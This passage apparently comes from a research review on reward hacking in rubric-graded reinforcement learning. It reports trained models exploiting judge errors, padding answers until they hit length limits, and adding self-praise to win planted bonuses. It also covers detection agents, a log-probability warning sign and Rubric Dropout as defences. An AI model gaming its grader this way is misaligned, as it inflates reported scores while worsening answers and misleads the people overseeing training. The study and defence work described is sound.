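Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases of rejected credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common. The café examples here are illustrations, and the real cases were medical and scientific.

| Error | Share | Case from the study | Café version |
|---|---|---|---|
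| Partly met compound criteria | 36.0% | The criterion requires at least three items, each explained, and the response only mentions several | The email must list the tasks and the Sunday deadline, and it lists only the tasks |
| Unstated content taken as stated | 34.6% | The response makes a recommendation without the required reason for it | The email must say the café is closed, and it says "Enjoy the week off" |
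| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | The response is on the right subject but never makes the required claim | The email must tell staff to empty the fridges, and it says "Remember the fridges" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The trained model seems to have exploited a few ordinary grading mistakes more and more often, without needing an unusual trick. Splitting compound criteria should remove many errors of the first kind.

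### When the rubric leaves out accuracy and concision

A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the original model. With the rubrics in front of them, the three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

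| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics partly explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Under 9% was on criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out. Over the run, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to see a doctor and similar warnings rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

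A rubric writer can list the ten facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. A model that adds more material will therefore include more of the listed facts and lose almost no points for its mistakes. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims because they were longer, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise.

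Adding criteria about faults is the obvious remedy, but the criteria have to be good. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the generated criteria about pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested whether rebalancing the weights would solve the problem, so they have shown only a correlation between the rubrics and the decline in quality.

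### The reference judges are also models

This evidence all depends on the three reference judges, which could also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. The judges' macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4% to 81.3%. Agreement between their unanimous rejections and the experts' "fail" labels was 80.5% in medicine and 80.3% in science.

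GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3% and 74.5% on the same test, so the experts also found it the weaker judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2% and 80.1%, as good as the reference judges, so we have no strong reason to assume the reference judges are right when they disagree with it. The 15–28% exploitation rate in its runs may include many criteria that an expert would have passed. The rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini is harder to dismiss, because any fixed bias in the reference judges would have affected the rate from the start.

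The experts had also labelled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody checked the reference judges on the answers that training produced, which were long, tailored to the rubric and the most likely to mislead a judge.

A more specific objection is that the judges who compared answers without rubrics had instructions that put long answers at a disadvantage. Their prompt made concision one of five qualities to rate, and it instructed them to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The study didn't ask people which answers they preferred, and a patient might reasonably give up some concision for completeness.

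The result was much milder on HealthBench questions, where faults carry more of the rubric's weight. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the comparisons where both kinds of judging produced a winner. The problem is probably real, but its size depends on the rubric and on how much the reader minds long answers.

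### Planting a flaw in the judge

One way to avoid the doubt about reference judges is to give the judge a known flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a phrase of blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model started to exploit the bonus.

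The model learned to exploit the grader in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It exploited features earlier if they already tended to appear in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, the words the grader favoured were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, and the model started to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and the model didn't start to exploit it until step 478.

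Self-praise lowered scores the most once it appeared. Training without a bonus raised the model's score on IFBench from 31.7% to 33.3%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7%. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8% to 47.4% without a bonus and fell to 36.1% with the self-praise bonus.

A model can only exploit an error that it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) studied this with maths answers and a judge built to accept any answer that wasn't in the usual box. One model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Before training, a team can sample a few thousand responses from the model and check which of the judge's errors already turn up.

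Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find where reward hacking starts, using the training logs. It receives the instructions, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones to guess what changed, then searches for the step where the change began. The better version found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted flaws were also crude, and a gradual increase in answer length might be harder to locate.

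### A warning sign inside the model

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, have it write ten responses to each question, and measure how likely the model finds each response with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. If the model gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A gap near zero means that the model already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

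The gap tracked the reference judges' scores in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the reference scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show this peak and were still at or near their highest at the end of training.

The method needs only the model and the rubrics. However, it can't detect when a rubric is incomplete, because its target is the response that the model writes with the rubric in view. If the rubric has no criterion for concision, for example, the target won't reflect it either.

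In the same test, the untrained model earned 75% of the medical rubric points when it could read the rubric and 25% when it couldn't. Training against GPT-4o-mini raised the score without the rubric to 38% at best, so showing the model the rubric helped much more than training it. The model could already do most of what the rubrics required, but it didn't know the requirements without seeing them.

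### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a simple remedy. Each training step leaves a new random selection of 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward. All responses to an instruction are graded on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A response that depends on one criterion that is easy to game therefore earns the reward less consistently than a response that is better in many ways.

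Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest model's HealthBench-Hard score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The decline in Claude's score was steeper in science. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

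This table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Model and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Nearly all the differences favour dropout, but most come from single runs. The researchers repeated one setting, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, and it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, slightly below the run without dropout. Gains of one to three points are therefore weak evidence, though the six- and seven-point gains for the 8B science model are more persuasive.

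Too much dropout can lower the score. In the 8B medical runs, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave 27.7, slightly below the result with no dropout. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses gave an even lower score, 27.0, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. One medical rubric has three criteria that all reward stating that an elbow injury becomes rare in older children. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same sentence. Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria as a block. This raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain came from the unstable 4B medical setting.

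Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 8B science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without. The peaks were close, at 69.8 and 67.5. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would therefore have given a better model than training with dropout to step 600.

To find that peak, a team needs a signal that isn't used in training. Claude was too expensive to grade every response, at about 20 times GPT-4o-mini's price per token, but a team could afford to have it grade answers to a few hundred test questions every 20 or 25 steps. Response length is easy to track, and a sudden increase is a good reason to read some answers. The team can also repair loopholes in the rubrics before training, as *RubricArmor* does. Before using the finished model, the team should have people compare its responses with the original model's, without showing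 them the rubric or telling them which model wrote each response.
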